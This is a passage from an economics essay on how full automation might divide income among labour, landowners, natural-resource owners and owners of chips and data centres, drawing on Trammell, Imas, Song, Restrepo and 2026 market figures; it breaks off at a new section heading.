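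Human goods are also a luxury here. When *K* is 5, a person with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buys none of them. Someone with half the average budget spends 20 per cent of it on human goods, someone with the average spends 52 per cent, and someone with ten times the average spends 81 per cent.

Most models of automation exclude this possibility by the way they add things up. They combine all goods into a single "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. Labour then keeps its share only if a shortage of workers holds back the building of machines as well as the staging of concerts, and once robots can build robots, it won't. Trammell separates the two. In each period the stock of machines grows by

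*sAK − δK*

where *s* is the fraction of machines that build other machines, *A* is the number each of them can build and *δ* is the fraction that wear out. If half of them build, each builder makes one a period and a tenth wear out, the stock grows by 40 per cent a period and increases tenfold in seven. Human labour does not appear in this formula, but it can still limit what people consume. The price of machines then falls relative to the price of concerts, whereas the single-output models hold that price fixed.

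Those models usually also assume that people divide their budgets in the same way however rich they are. This simplifies the mathematics but rules out luxuries, goods that take up a larger share of people's budgets as they get richer.

### Time and new kinds of goods

Trammell still expects labour's share to fall, partly because enjoying a human service takes time. Today people mostly buy labour to get things they can use without giving up much else. If machines made all those things, the only remaining reason to pay a person would be human contact, which the customer has to be present for. Someone who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on the steadily improving alternatives that machines provide.

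To show the effect, Trammell changes the formula to

*u = (1 − L)N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + L*

where *L* is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-intrinsic goods and *N* is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Time with people is worth 1 and time with machines is worth *N(1 − e⁻ᴷ)*. If *N* is 2, people spend all their time on human goods while *K* is below 0.69 and none once it is higher. Beyond that point they would turn down a human performance even if it were free. Trammell compares this to someone who prefers a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver. Making the Uber free would not change which one they took, because they can ride in only one car at a time.

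The switch is so abrupt because the formula makes the fortieth hour of human company in a week as valuable as the first. If the value declined with each hour, people would probably keep a few hours and might pay a lot for them. The objection is also weaker for Imas's example of the doctor, since hearing a diagnosis from a person takes no longer than hearing it from a machine. Using a handmade bowl also takes no more time than using a factory-made one, although Trammell points out that cupboard space, appetite and physical stamina are limited too.

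His other main argument concerns goods that do not exist yet. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reason that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and will spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers by comparison, because inventors kept producing things that no number of horses could replace, such as cars and smartphones. In the United States today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent.

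In the mathematics, new goods raise the ceiling on the satisfaction that machines can provide. Trammell writes the machine term as *N(1 − e⁻ᴷᐟᴺ)*, where *N* is now that ceiling. With *L* at 1 again, labour's share depends on whether invention keeps pace with production:

| *K* | Share if *N* stays at 10 | Share if *N* rises in step with *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 50 | 52 per cent | 2 per cent |
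| 100 | 99 per cent | 1 per cent |

Coca-Cola illustrates the right-hand column. The supply of fizzy drinks per American has multiplied over the past century, and the company can limit its own output to the most profitable level. The original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent as competitors invented new drinks. If the rest of the supply had consisted of one rival drink, people would have tired of it and Coke's share would have risen.

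Hubmer's work supports Trammell as well as Imas. Although richer households favour labour-intensive goods, and machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, America's labour share has fallen in recent decades. Hubmer attributes the fall to technology creating new uses for capital faster than rising incomes increased the demand for labour.

Imas responds that the decline of craftsmen is weak evidence about the future, because most households were too poor to refuse a machine-made shirt at a fraction of the price. He suggests looking at billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers, in a comment under the essay, that a rich person in medieval England would have been a bad guide to how an American on 40,000 dollars spends money in 2026, because the American has far more to choose from. Trammell's argument seems stronger to me, at least over the long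 run, since AI that could do all other work could also invent new products. But it does not establish that human identity will attract buyers as weakly as a soft drink's brand does. People still pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch the programs that beat them.

### Owners who would rather invest

Demand for human work also depends on how much of their income people spend rather than save. People may insist on a human barista, but few care who builds a data centre, so once machines can build machines, only consumption supports demand for human work. If people consumed 30 per cent of national income and spent half of that on human services, labour's share of national income would be 15 per cent.

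Patel notes that the richest people already behave roughly this way. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth remains in Meta, which uses its profits to build data centres instead of paying them out for him to spend. Trammell adds that someone who never tires of what capital can do will save more than others and end up with most of the wealth. The economy's labour share would then approach the share of that person's spending that goes to workers. The motive could be something other than greed, such as a wish to live for centuries or a philanthropist's plan to create as many happy artificial minds as possible.

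Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. He points out that industrial magnates of the past built libraries, and argues that if people had enough of what machines make, the return on investment would fall and the rich would consume more. But he concedes that he has no answer if a few people who do want wealth for its own sake become rich enough to dominate the economy. Trammell thinks such people already exist, and that they have not come to dominate the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

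The desire for status that Imas relies on could also draw spending away from labour. A rich person can impress others by employing a large staff, but also by owning a rocket company or ranking higher on a list of billionaires. Beachfront land and other scarce assets would compete for the same money.

### A high share, a small share or a few stars

Imas and Trammell disagree more about the very long run than about the coming decades. Imas claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of a rich economy, but not that labour's share will rise or even hold steady. Trammell expects the share to approach zero eventually, but allows that it could settle at a low level, such as under 5 per cent, or stay higher only because of a few top entertainers.

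Workers would fare very differently under these outcomes. If output per person rose twentyfold and labour kept 60 per cent of income, pay would also rise twentyfold. If labour's share fell to 5 per cent, total pay would still be two-thirds higher than now, because 5 per cent of 20 is 1, while 60 per cent of today's output of 1 is 0.6. If that pay were spread across nurses, teachers and waiters, most workers would be better off, though far behind the owners of capital. But if stars took four-fifths of it, all other workers would share a third of what workers earn today.

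How widely the money spreads depends largely on whether one worker can serve many customers. A singer can reach millions through a recording, while a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time. The care and teaching jobs that Imas emphasises would therefore tend to provide many modest incomes, while work like that of Trammell's examples, the footballer Lionel Messi and the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, would tend to provide a few enormous ones.

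Past growth has created demand for ordinary workers. Comin, Mestieri and Ana Danieli find that as people get richer, they buy more from sectors that employ many low-skilled and high-skilled workers. In their model, this shift accounts for 90 per cent of the increase in low-skill occupations' share of American wages between 1980 and 2016, and 35 per cent of the increase in high-skill occupations' share. But few of those workers competed with a machine that could do their whole job.

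### Poorer countries and missing evidence

Imas limits his argument mainly to rich countries, where people with higher incomes can buy more human services. Many poorer countries depend on making standard goods for rich ones. If machines in the rich countries made those goods, the exporters would lose their customers, and they could not export in-person services such as waiting tables instead. In the podcast discussion, Imas also says AI could spread to countries such as Nigeria and raise their capabilities, which would be a better outcome, but he says economists have done too little work on the question to judge.

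A similar problem could arise inside a rich country. Cheap goods help people only if they have some income, and a laid-off office worker with no shares cannot hire a therapist. If most income went to a small group of owners, demand for human services would depend on that group's tastes.

Imas says economists lack the data to settle the matter, and in Patel's transcript he describes what he would collect. Researchers would offer people a fully automated service and versions of it in which a human does one task, then measure how much more people would pay for each human version. Repeating this across occupations would show which jobs are relational and how quickly demand falls as the human version becomes more expensive. Governments would also need better records of which jobs are appearing and disappearing, since the main American database of occupational tasks is, in his view, poor and seldom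 updated.

Such tests would have to continue for years, because people may become used to machines. Imas mentions the argument that patients will come to see an AI therapist as the better product. He thinks a taste for human company may have deep evolutionary roots, but he does not predict that it will last. Patel raises the harder problem that nobody can measure today how much people will want a drug or a form of entertainment that AI has yet to invent.

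## Land, natural resources and other assets that cannot be multiplied

Abundance would change which things are scarce without ending scarcity, as Imas puts it. Machines cannot multiply people or land, so if robots could make nearly everything else, the owners of land, mineral deposits or famous paintings might still earn scarcity rents after ordinary machines had become cheap.

An asset earns a lasting rent only if its supply is fixed, it has no good substitute, and buyers keep wanting more of what it provides as they get richer. Few assets meet all three conditions, and most of those that do are a tiny part of the economy.

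### Farmland, minerals, beaches and patents

The supply of farmland hardly grows, but farmers have learned to get more food from each acre. If yields double while people eat the same amount, half the land can feed everyone, and landowners have to compete for tenants. Song (2026) proves a general version of this in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, using computing capacity as the example. If demand for a product is fixed, technology that keeps making a fixed input more productive drives the input's rent towards zero. Land far from cities is already cheap in places. Pasture in Montana costs about 920 dollars an acre, according to Trammell and Patel, so the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres.

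Minerals have not become scarcer so far because supply has kept expanding. The Earth contains a fixed amount of copper, but miners keep finding more of it and extracting it more cheaply. Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2019) report in *Non-renewable resources, technological change and endogenous growth* that annual use of metals, fossil fuels and other non-renewable resources rose from about 5 kilograms per person in 1700 to roughly 3,000. Over the long run, their inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat or fell. Buyers also switch to substitutes when they can. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell points out that people have moved from animal power to coal, oil, natural gas and solar energy.

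Natural beaches and historical artefacts do better, since nobody can make another original *Mona Lisa*. Trammell and Patel imagine "quadrillionaires" bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. New inventions could still draw spending away from beaches, as Trammell argues they did from Coca-Cola. They would do so less easily if people wanted a beach because their rivals could not have it. Artefacts are also a very small market. Trammell values the *Mona Lisa*, the world's most valuable painting, at about $900 million, while the world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services every year.

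Law and secrecy can also keep a supply fixed. A patent stops rivals from making a drug, and a trade secret stops them from learning how. A permit may give its holder the use of a restricted road lane or a cleared flight path for a private jet. Trammell lists all of these among goods that could stay scarce, but he has no figures for what they earn. Patents expire, and a rival's AI might invent a different drug before then or work out a trade secret. Each patent could therefore earn money only briefly, though patents as a group could earn more than they do now if AI kept producing new inventions. Governments can issue more permits at any time, but a restricted lane slows down if too many people may use it.

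### City land and closeness to jobs

The price of a house covers the building and the land under it. Robots that built houses cheaply would reduce the value of existing buildings, as cheap new cars reduce the price of used ones. The land is valuable mainly because it is close to other people, as Patel says in his discussion with Imas and Trammell. For many buyers, that has meant living near jobs.

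Suppose a job in a city pays 60 dollars a day more than any job near a distant town, and the two places are equally pleasant. A worker will pay up to 60 dollars a day more to live in the city. If many workers compete for a few homes, landlords collect most of the difference. If machines then take over the work, the extra rent disappears, although the city has no more land than before.

Trammell and Patel expect this to hurt ordinary homeowners. Their example is the million or so single-family houses around Kansas City, which are no use for making computers, robots or energy and which the very rich will not want. They have no evidence from house prices for this, and people live in cities to be near friends, schools and restaurants as well as jobs. If Imas is right about the demand for human services, nurses and waiters would still need to live near their customers. Trammell and Patel also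 accept that land under business parks could become more valuable. The homeowners most likely to lose are those in commuter suburbs that have little appeal beyond access to jobs.

In some cities, planning rules also keep housing scarce, so part of the price of a home is the price of permission to build. A government could remove that part by changing the rules, with or without AI.

### Ricardo's account of rent and Henry George's claim

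Economists have argued for two centuries about whether progress enriches landowners. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo defined rent as what a landlord receives for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". His definition excludes payment for barns or drainage, which are capital.

Suppose three fields need the same seed and labour but produce 100, 80 and 60 sacks of grain. While there is more of the best land than farmers need, nobody pays to use it. As the population grows, farmers have to use the second field as well. A farmer can now take the second field for nothing or pay 20 sacks for the best one, and ends up with 80 sacks either way. Once farmers need the third field too, rent rises to 40 sacks on the best field and 20 on the second, although the landlords have done nothing to earn the increase.

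Energy sites work the same way. If solar power costs 2 cents a kilowatt-hour to produce in a desert and 5 cents at the cloudiest site in use, the desert's owner can charge up to 3 cents for access. If better panels cut those costs to 1 cent and 2 cents, the maximum charge falls to 1 cent, even though the desert is as sunny as before. Oil gives the Gulf states a similar advantage today, and Trammell and Patel say this is why American firms are building data centres there.

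Better farming could also hurt Ricardo's landlords. If the two best fields could feed everyone, farmers would abandon the third and rents would fall. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American journalist Henry George argued that progress raises rent anyway. He thought that a growing population pushes farmers onto worse land and also makes some places far more productive, because people gain from working close together. Better techniques save labour, but people then use that labour to make more of other things, which also takes land. George concluded that rent tends to grow even faster than productive power, which keeps wages close to bare subsistence.

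Over the next century, contrary to this theory, wages rose enormously and land's share of income shrank as farming became a smaller part of the economy. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek describes the Industrial Revolution as a move from an economy based mainly on land to one based mainly on labour. Workers did well because the new machines needed people to run them. Full automation would end that need, so George's theory could apply to a fully automated economy even if it was wrong about the industrial age.

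### Song's test of George's claim

Song's model shows when automation would raise rents. People in it want goods made by machines, a fixed good such as land, and a basic resource, which could be energy. They can use the resource directly or put it into the machines. The total rent on land is

*(β/γ)(M − qX)*

where *M* is the total amount of the basic resource, *q* is the price of machine-made goods and *X* is the quantity people buy, so *qX* is what they spend on them. The constants *β* and *γ* measure how much people want land and direct use of the resource.

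The formula follows from how people divide their budgets. After buying machine-made goods, they spend the rest on land and the basic resource in the ratio *β* to *γ*. The machines use *qX* of the resource, leaving *M − qX* for direct use, so spending on land must be *β/γ* times that amount.

Suppose *β* equals *γ*, *M* is 100, and people at first spend 60 on machine-made goods. Rent is then 40. Total income is 140, because landowners receive the rent on top of the 100 units of the resource. If automation cuts the price of machine-made goods to a quarter, the effect on rent depends on how much more of them people buy:

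| Price | Quantity bought | Spending on machine-made goods | Rent | Rent as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 29 per cent |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 44 per cent |
| 0.25 | 240 | 60 | 40 | 29 per cent |
| 0.25 | 360 | 90 | 10 | 9 per cent |

Rent doubles if people buy only a third more machine-made goods, stays the same if they buy four times as much, and falls if they buy six times as much. George's claim therefore holds in this model only if people tire of these goods quickly enough to spend less on them in total. In Trammell's example of concerts, labour's share of income rises under the same condition. Landowners and musicians would gain together, but both would lose if inventors kept creating new machine-made goods that people want.

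In the best case for landowners, spending on machine-made goods would fall to nothing and rent would reach 100 out of a total income of 200. It could not go higher, because people want direct use of the basic resource as much as they want land.

Higher rents would not necessarily price out people who own no land either. Suppose ten households each have 10 units of the resource, one of them owns all the land, and each household's spending on machine-made goods falls from 6 units to 2. A landless household then has 8 units left instead of 4, but rents have also doubled, so it can rent as much land as before. It would be able to rent less if its own resources shrank, for example if it lived on wages and wages fell.

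The model is theoretical, and Song's simulations use invented data. In one simulation, machines become 100,000 times more productive. The price of the fixed good rises from about 2.8 to 9.9 if people tire of machine-made goods quickly, and falls from about 3.8 to 0.05 if they tire slowly. These results check the algebra but do not show which case is closer to reality. The model also has only one fixed good, whose supply stays the same whatever its price. If high rents led people to reclaim land from the sea or build taller blocks of flats, prices would rise by less.

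### What natural resources earn today

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) puts natural resources' share of the world's income below 5 per cent, and at about 3 per cent in 2019, counting income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The share has risen and fallen with fuel prices but has shown no trend over the past half-century, during which the world's population doubled. In farming societies, land alone earned more than 20 per cent of income.

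Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of GDP in the United States, according to Trammell's Forethought essay. Even this figure overstates the income from the deposits themselves, because it includes miners' wages and the return on mining equipment.

Eden and Kuruc leave out urban land because people can build more cities. They think it is expensive because people want to live near each other, not because nature is scarce. Trammell and Patel note that the share would be much higher with urban land included. The difference matters for George's argument, which was about all landlords, and for how much a land tax could raise.

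Whether the share stays low depends on how easily capital and labour can replace natural resources. Eden and Kuruc use a version of the constant-elasticity formula in which

*resource share ÷ all other income = c(E/G)ʳ*, where *r = 1 − 1/σ*

Here *E* is the quantity of natural resources, *G* is the quantity of capital and labour combined, *c* is a constant and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If resources start with 3 per cent of income and their quantity never changes, growth in everything else has these effects on their share:

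| Elasticity | *G* grows 10-fold | *G* grows 100-fold | *G* grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 per cent | 76 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 0.8 | 5 per cent | 9 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1 | 3 per cent | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

Eden and Kuruc conclude that the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs has been about 1. Since 1970, capital and labour have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber and wild fish, yet resources' share of income has stayed flat. They warn against applying this estimate far outside past experience. They study populations near today's size, which is very different from a 1,000-fold increase in machines.

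Another possible explanation for the low, flat share is that resource-saving inventions have kept pace with growth. Eden and Kuruc cite work by John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson, who found that resources can be very hard to replace in the short run and still earn a steady share over decades, provided that inventors keep finding ways to use less of them. AI could speed up both those inventions and the growth that makes them necessary.

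### The approach to physical limits

Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low for a long time and then, presumably, to rise to 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

Land rents could stay low at first after full automation because so much space is unused. Today a factory has to be near people with the right skills, but a fully automated one could stand in a desert. The owner of a sunny pasture cannot charge much if the next one is just as sunny and still empty. Ricardo's landlords are in the same position before the good land runs out.

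Eventually, spare energy and space would run out. A new robot would then need energy and space that existing robots were already using, and robot owners would bid against each other for both. Because investors could still build more robots, competition would push each robot's earnings down towards the cost of replacing it. Almost all the remaining income would go to the owners of land and energy, much as Henry George predicted for landowners, though his prediction has not held so far.

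The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries roughly 4,000 times as much energy as people now use, so energy use could double about twelve times before reaching that limit. At 3 per cent growth a year, that would take about 280 years. At 18 per cent a year, the rate that output growth reaches in Korinek and Suh's model when full automation takes twenty years, it would take about 50. Shortages would begin earlier, because solar panels could not cover every ocean and forest and are not perfectly efficient. More efficient machines would postpone them, and so would factories in space, which Trammell and Patel consider possible.

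The idea that natural resources' share of income would reach 100 per cent is a conjecture about a distant limit. It requires resources to be hard to replace, since their share would never rise if the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs were 1. Energy is plausibly hard to replace, because every machine needs some. The conjecture also requires spending on everything else that stays scarce, including human performers, to shrink to almost nothing as a share of income.

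## Data centres, chips and electricity as sources of income

If machines did all the work, nearly everything would depend on chips, yet a data centre could still lose most of its value within a few years. Unlike land, chips can be made in greater numbers, and new chips are better than old ones.

### The rental formula

To work out what a machine has to earn, economists ask what it costs to own for a year:

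*yearly rent = price × (interest + depreciation + yearly fall in price)*

Suppose some hardware costs 100, and the owner could have lent that money at 8 per cent interest. Each year, a tenth of the hardware wears out and equivalent new hardware gets 30 per cent cheaper. The hardware must earn about 48 in its first year, of which only 8 is a return on the investment and 40 makes up for lost value. (The exact total is 45, because the tenth that wears out cannot also fall in price.)

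If owners compete, rents fall along with the price of new hardware:

| Year | Price of equivalent new hardware | Original hardware still working | Owner's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 per cent | 48 |
| 2 | 70 | 90 per cent | 30 |
| 3 | 49 | 81 per cent | 19 |
| 4 | 34 | 73 per cent | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 66 per cent | 8 |

After five years, what is left would sell for about 10. Land that cost 100 and kept its price would have to earn only 8 a year.

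A 30 per cent fall in price is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which makes a fixed amount of computing about 33 per cent cheaper each year. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of chips from the market leader, Nvidia.

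The formula also shows why buying chips with borrowed money is risky. If someone borrows 80 to buy hardware worth 100, the hardware is worth 63 a year later. Unless they have repaid enough of the loan from the rent, they owe more than the hardware would sell for.

### High rents in late 2026

At present, chips earn far more than the formula requires. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers were renewing long leases on its old Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026) also reports that she said rents for the newer B300 chip had risen by more than 60 per cent since its launch.

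In late November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised its estimates for Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, by 144,700 B300 chips, 300 megawatts and 11.4 billion dollars. By a rough calculation, that is about 79,000 dollars per chip, including its share of the site. At the rates in the example, each chip should earn about 38,000 dollars in its first year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rent of 10.85 dollars an hour, or 95,000 dollars a year if the chip is never idle, which is about two and a half times as much. At that rent, the chip would pay for itself in ten months, before the costs of electricity and staff.

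Actual rental prices are probably lower than advertised ones. The older H100 rents for 2.74 dollars an hour in actual transactions, 22 per cent below the median advertised price of 3.53 dollars (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). With the same discount, and with no customer for a quarter of the time, a B300 would still earn about 56,000 dollars.

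Rents this high encourage firms to build more capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and firms can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. Rents will stay high only if demand grows as quickly as supply, which it has so far. Kress said that the number of tokens (pieces of text that AI models read and write) passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models, had risen 35-fold in a year.

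She also said that the price of a token had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. AI can get cheaper while chips get more expensive because each chip does more work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work, so the price of the work could have fallen by more than 40 per cent with no change in the rent for computing power.

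One sign that demand may be slowing is that total spending on large AI models rose by only 8 per cent from October to November, after growing by 40 per cent in October. Paid use rose by 79 per cent, but the average price fell by 39 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If falling prices outweighed the growth in use, total spending would fall, leaving less money to pay for chips. One month is too short a period to tell whether demand is slowing.

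### Chips and memory

A data centre's owner does not keep all of this money, because suppliers who cannot expand quickly can raise their prices. Nvidia, which designs chips and pays other companies to make them, had a gross margin of 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Products that it sold for 100 dollars therefore cost it about 25 dollars to supply. Some of the difference pays for research, but much of it is probably scarcity rent. Competitors can take that rent away, and AI that could do all human work could presumably design competing chips. Broadcom already supplies Google's own AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

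Factories for advanced chips are harder to add. Only one company in the world makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, as Fair Observer's *Abundance Has a Landlord* (2026) points out. Chinese firms have to manage with older methods, and the effect is visible at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

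| Site | Cost | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | $6.4 billion | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Google, Fort Wayne | $6.6 billion | 173 MW | 383,000 |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | $47.2 billion | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

Google has almost five times Huawei's capacity for about the same money and electricity. Horinger has about 5.5 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI put it at 7 per cent in early November, before revising its figures for Colossus 2. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

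Memory is also scarce. According to the market researcher IDC, cited by Android Authority in December 2026, supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity. Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because of multi-year memory contracts. Such contracts encourage memory makers to build factories, which will eventually reduce the scarcity rent they earn. Supply could expand quickly in China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

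### Electricity, land and permits

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, but chips cannot run without it. Kress suggested that a one-gigawatt data centre might take in nearly 50 billion dollars a year. That agrees with the B300 figures. A gigawatt can run about 480,000 of those chips, which would bring in 46 billion dollars a year at 95,000 dollars each. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power costs about 0.9 billion dollars a year. An operator could pay five times that price and still spend less than a tenth of its revenue on power.

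The owner of a power station near a good site could charge a great deal, if regulators allowed it, because connecting to the grid is slow. Fair Observer describes queues that can take years to clear and counties where the transmission system needs a decade of upgrades, while a data centre takes two years to build. By Kress's figures, opening three months earlier is worth more than 10 billion dollars per gigawatt.

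Operators are responding to scarce grid connections by generating their own power. The largest projects proposed in 2025 were multi-gigawatt campuses that would build and run their own supply off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Many of these plans may fail. If they succeed, grid connections will lose much of their scarcity value, because manufacturers can make more gas turbines and solar panels, just as they can make more chips.

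Empty land is plentiful, and a data centre campus with its own power could use land far from any transmission line, but it would still need permission to build. Fair Observer counts permits and water rights among the assets that money cannot create. These may stay scarce the longest, since even a power station built by robots would need a government permit. Governments could, however, end this scarcity whenever they chose.

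### Operators and model developers

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. They could keep rents high by building less, but they are building more, and each seems to fear falling behind the others more than it fears a glut. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI projected in June that their combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

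Oracle is the clearest example of the financial strain. Fair Observer reports that Oracle invested about 56 billion dollars in one financial year, spent roughly 24 billion more than it took in and owed around 130 billion. Its shares fell by about 64 per cent from their peak. Investors doubted that Oracle could service its debt, but few argued that the data centres were worthless.

Companies that own data centres often rent them to others. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, for example, but Anthropic uses it. In Ohio, the developer SB Energy plans nine buildings that will supply OpenAI with about 4.25 gigawatts on 20-year leases, and Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to 105 billion dollars of the obligations. Fair Observer puts the economic life of an AI chip at three to six years, so the buildings will outlast several generations of chips. The owner of the buildings has a steadier income than the owner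 of the chips, as long as the tenant or the guarantor can pay. If the boom ends in a crash, Fair Observer expects indebted firms to sell their buildings, land and grid connections cheaply to the companies with the most cash.

Model developers pay for much of the data centres, chips and electricity. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. A developer mainly owns software, which costs almost nothing to copy, so its income depends on having a model that others lack. That advantage can be brief. In cybersecurity, the best models anyone can download are only six or seven months behind the best private ones.

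Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income that goes to AI software to fall to zero eventually, though it might soar first. If AI could operate many of the machines that people operate now, good software would be scarce and hardware would be plentiful for a time. But once copies of the software were running on every suitable machine, only more machines could raise output, and the income would go to the machines' owners. This assumes that hardware and software are gross complements, so that better software cannot make up for a lack of machines. It also leaves out monopoly power, which could let a developer that stayed well ahead of its rivals keep a large share for much longer.

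Growiec and colleagues count robots and other machinery as hardware. Restrepo concludes that almost all income will go to compute, but treats compute as a bundle of energy and computing power when work is physical, so the two views differ less than they seem to. In either case, an investor who owned only chips could miss much of the income. If robots were scarcer than chips, the scarcity rent would go to robot owners.

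### Shortage and glut

Restrepo assumes that there is always more useful work for compute to do. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, drops that assumption. In his model, AI attempts problems, and each one it solves is worth the same amount. Suppose that amount is one dollar, each attempt uses one unit of compute, and AI solves 80 per cent of the problems it attempts. With 100 units of compute and 150 problems, compute is scarce, so each unit earns 80 cents on average and the right to work on a problem costs nothing. With only 90 problems, ten units of compute are idle. Their owners undercut the others until the rent on compute falls to zero, and the 80 cents goes to whoever controls the problem, such as a hospital with patients to diagnose or a firm with exclusive access to its customers' records.

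Garicano then adds entrepreneurs who create new problems for AI to work on. Creating a problem means specifying a job, finding the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. If this costs 30 cents, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until compute is scarce again, and each unit of compute earns the remaining 50 cents. If it costs 80 cents or more, nobody creates new problems and the glut of compute continues. Whether the glut lasts therefore depends on whether AI can also do this preparatory work cheaply. Under full automation it presumably could, which makes a lasting glut less likely, though laws on liability or access to data could keep the cost high.

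Rent on real chips could not stay at zero for ever, because nobody would replace the chips that wore out. If a tenth wore out each year, a stock 20 per cent larger than needed would shrink to the right size in about two years. Rent would then have to rise to the level in the formula before anyone bought new chips. The recovery would take longer if better software kept reducing the number of chips the work required. Either way, investors who bought just before the glut would not get their money back.

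In Song's model, a stock of compute that nobody could add to could still lose almost all its rent if technology kept improving while demand for its output stayed fixed. A hundred chips are not scarce once ten can do all the work that customers want. Rent can rise, however, if output is subject to a limit that better technology cannot remove, such as a law that lets a data centre answer only a million medical questions a day. Customers who want more than that bid up the price, and the owner collects the increase. In Song's simulations, which use invented numbers, total compute rent falls from 64 to almost zero in the first case and rises from 446 to 607 in the second.

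Most of the bottlenecks of 2026 are closer to the first case. A grid connection limits how much electricity a site can use, but not how much work the site can do with that electricity, as the comparison between Fort Wayne and Horinger shows. Connections and permits are valuable now because demand is growing even faster than efficiency. If efficiency caught up with demand, they could lose that value without anyone building another power line.

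### A large share of income and an ordinary return

Owners of compute could together receive nearly all income even if each chip earned very little, because their total income depends on the number of chips as well as the rent on each. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year and the rent on each unit of computing power falls by a third, total rent still grows by two-thirds.

In Restrepo's model, the rent on a unit of compute eventually settles at a fixed level. When machine compute grew from 900 units to 9,900 in the earlier example, labour's share of income fell from 10 to 1 per cent, but each unit of compute earned what it had before. Someone who owned nine units at the start and bought no more would see their share fall from 0.9 per cent to 0.09 per cent. To maintain that share, they would have to reinvest most of what they earned.

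Rent can rise or fall on the way to that level. If the amount of compute limits automation, Restrepo finds that the value of each unit falls steadily as more becomes available. If the limit is knowledge of how to automate tasks, each breakthrough creates new work for existing chips and their value can jump. The rising rents on old Hopper chips look more like the second case, although shortages of memory and power could also explain them.

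Much of the rent would also go towards replacing lost value. In the first example, this took 40 of every 48 dollars. If chips earned 90 per cent of a country's gross income, their owners could therefore have far less than that to spend.

The return could be higher than 8 per cent. In Restrepo's model, adding compute does not push its rent below the fixed level, so cheaper chips would mean higher returns. If hardware that earned 48 a year cost only 80, and wore out and fell in price at the same rate as before, its owner would make 20 per cent. Nobody would then lend at 8 per cent, and interest rates would rise until bank savings returned about as much as a data centre, apart from a reward for the data centre's extra risk.

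## Who would own the capital

If most income came from capital, a household's income would depend on how much capital it had when wages lost their importance and how much it added afterwards. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs. Piketty thought wealth had always tended to concentrate in this way, which Trammell and Patel think is wrong about the past but probably right about an automated future.

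### The starting distribution

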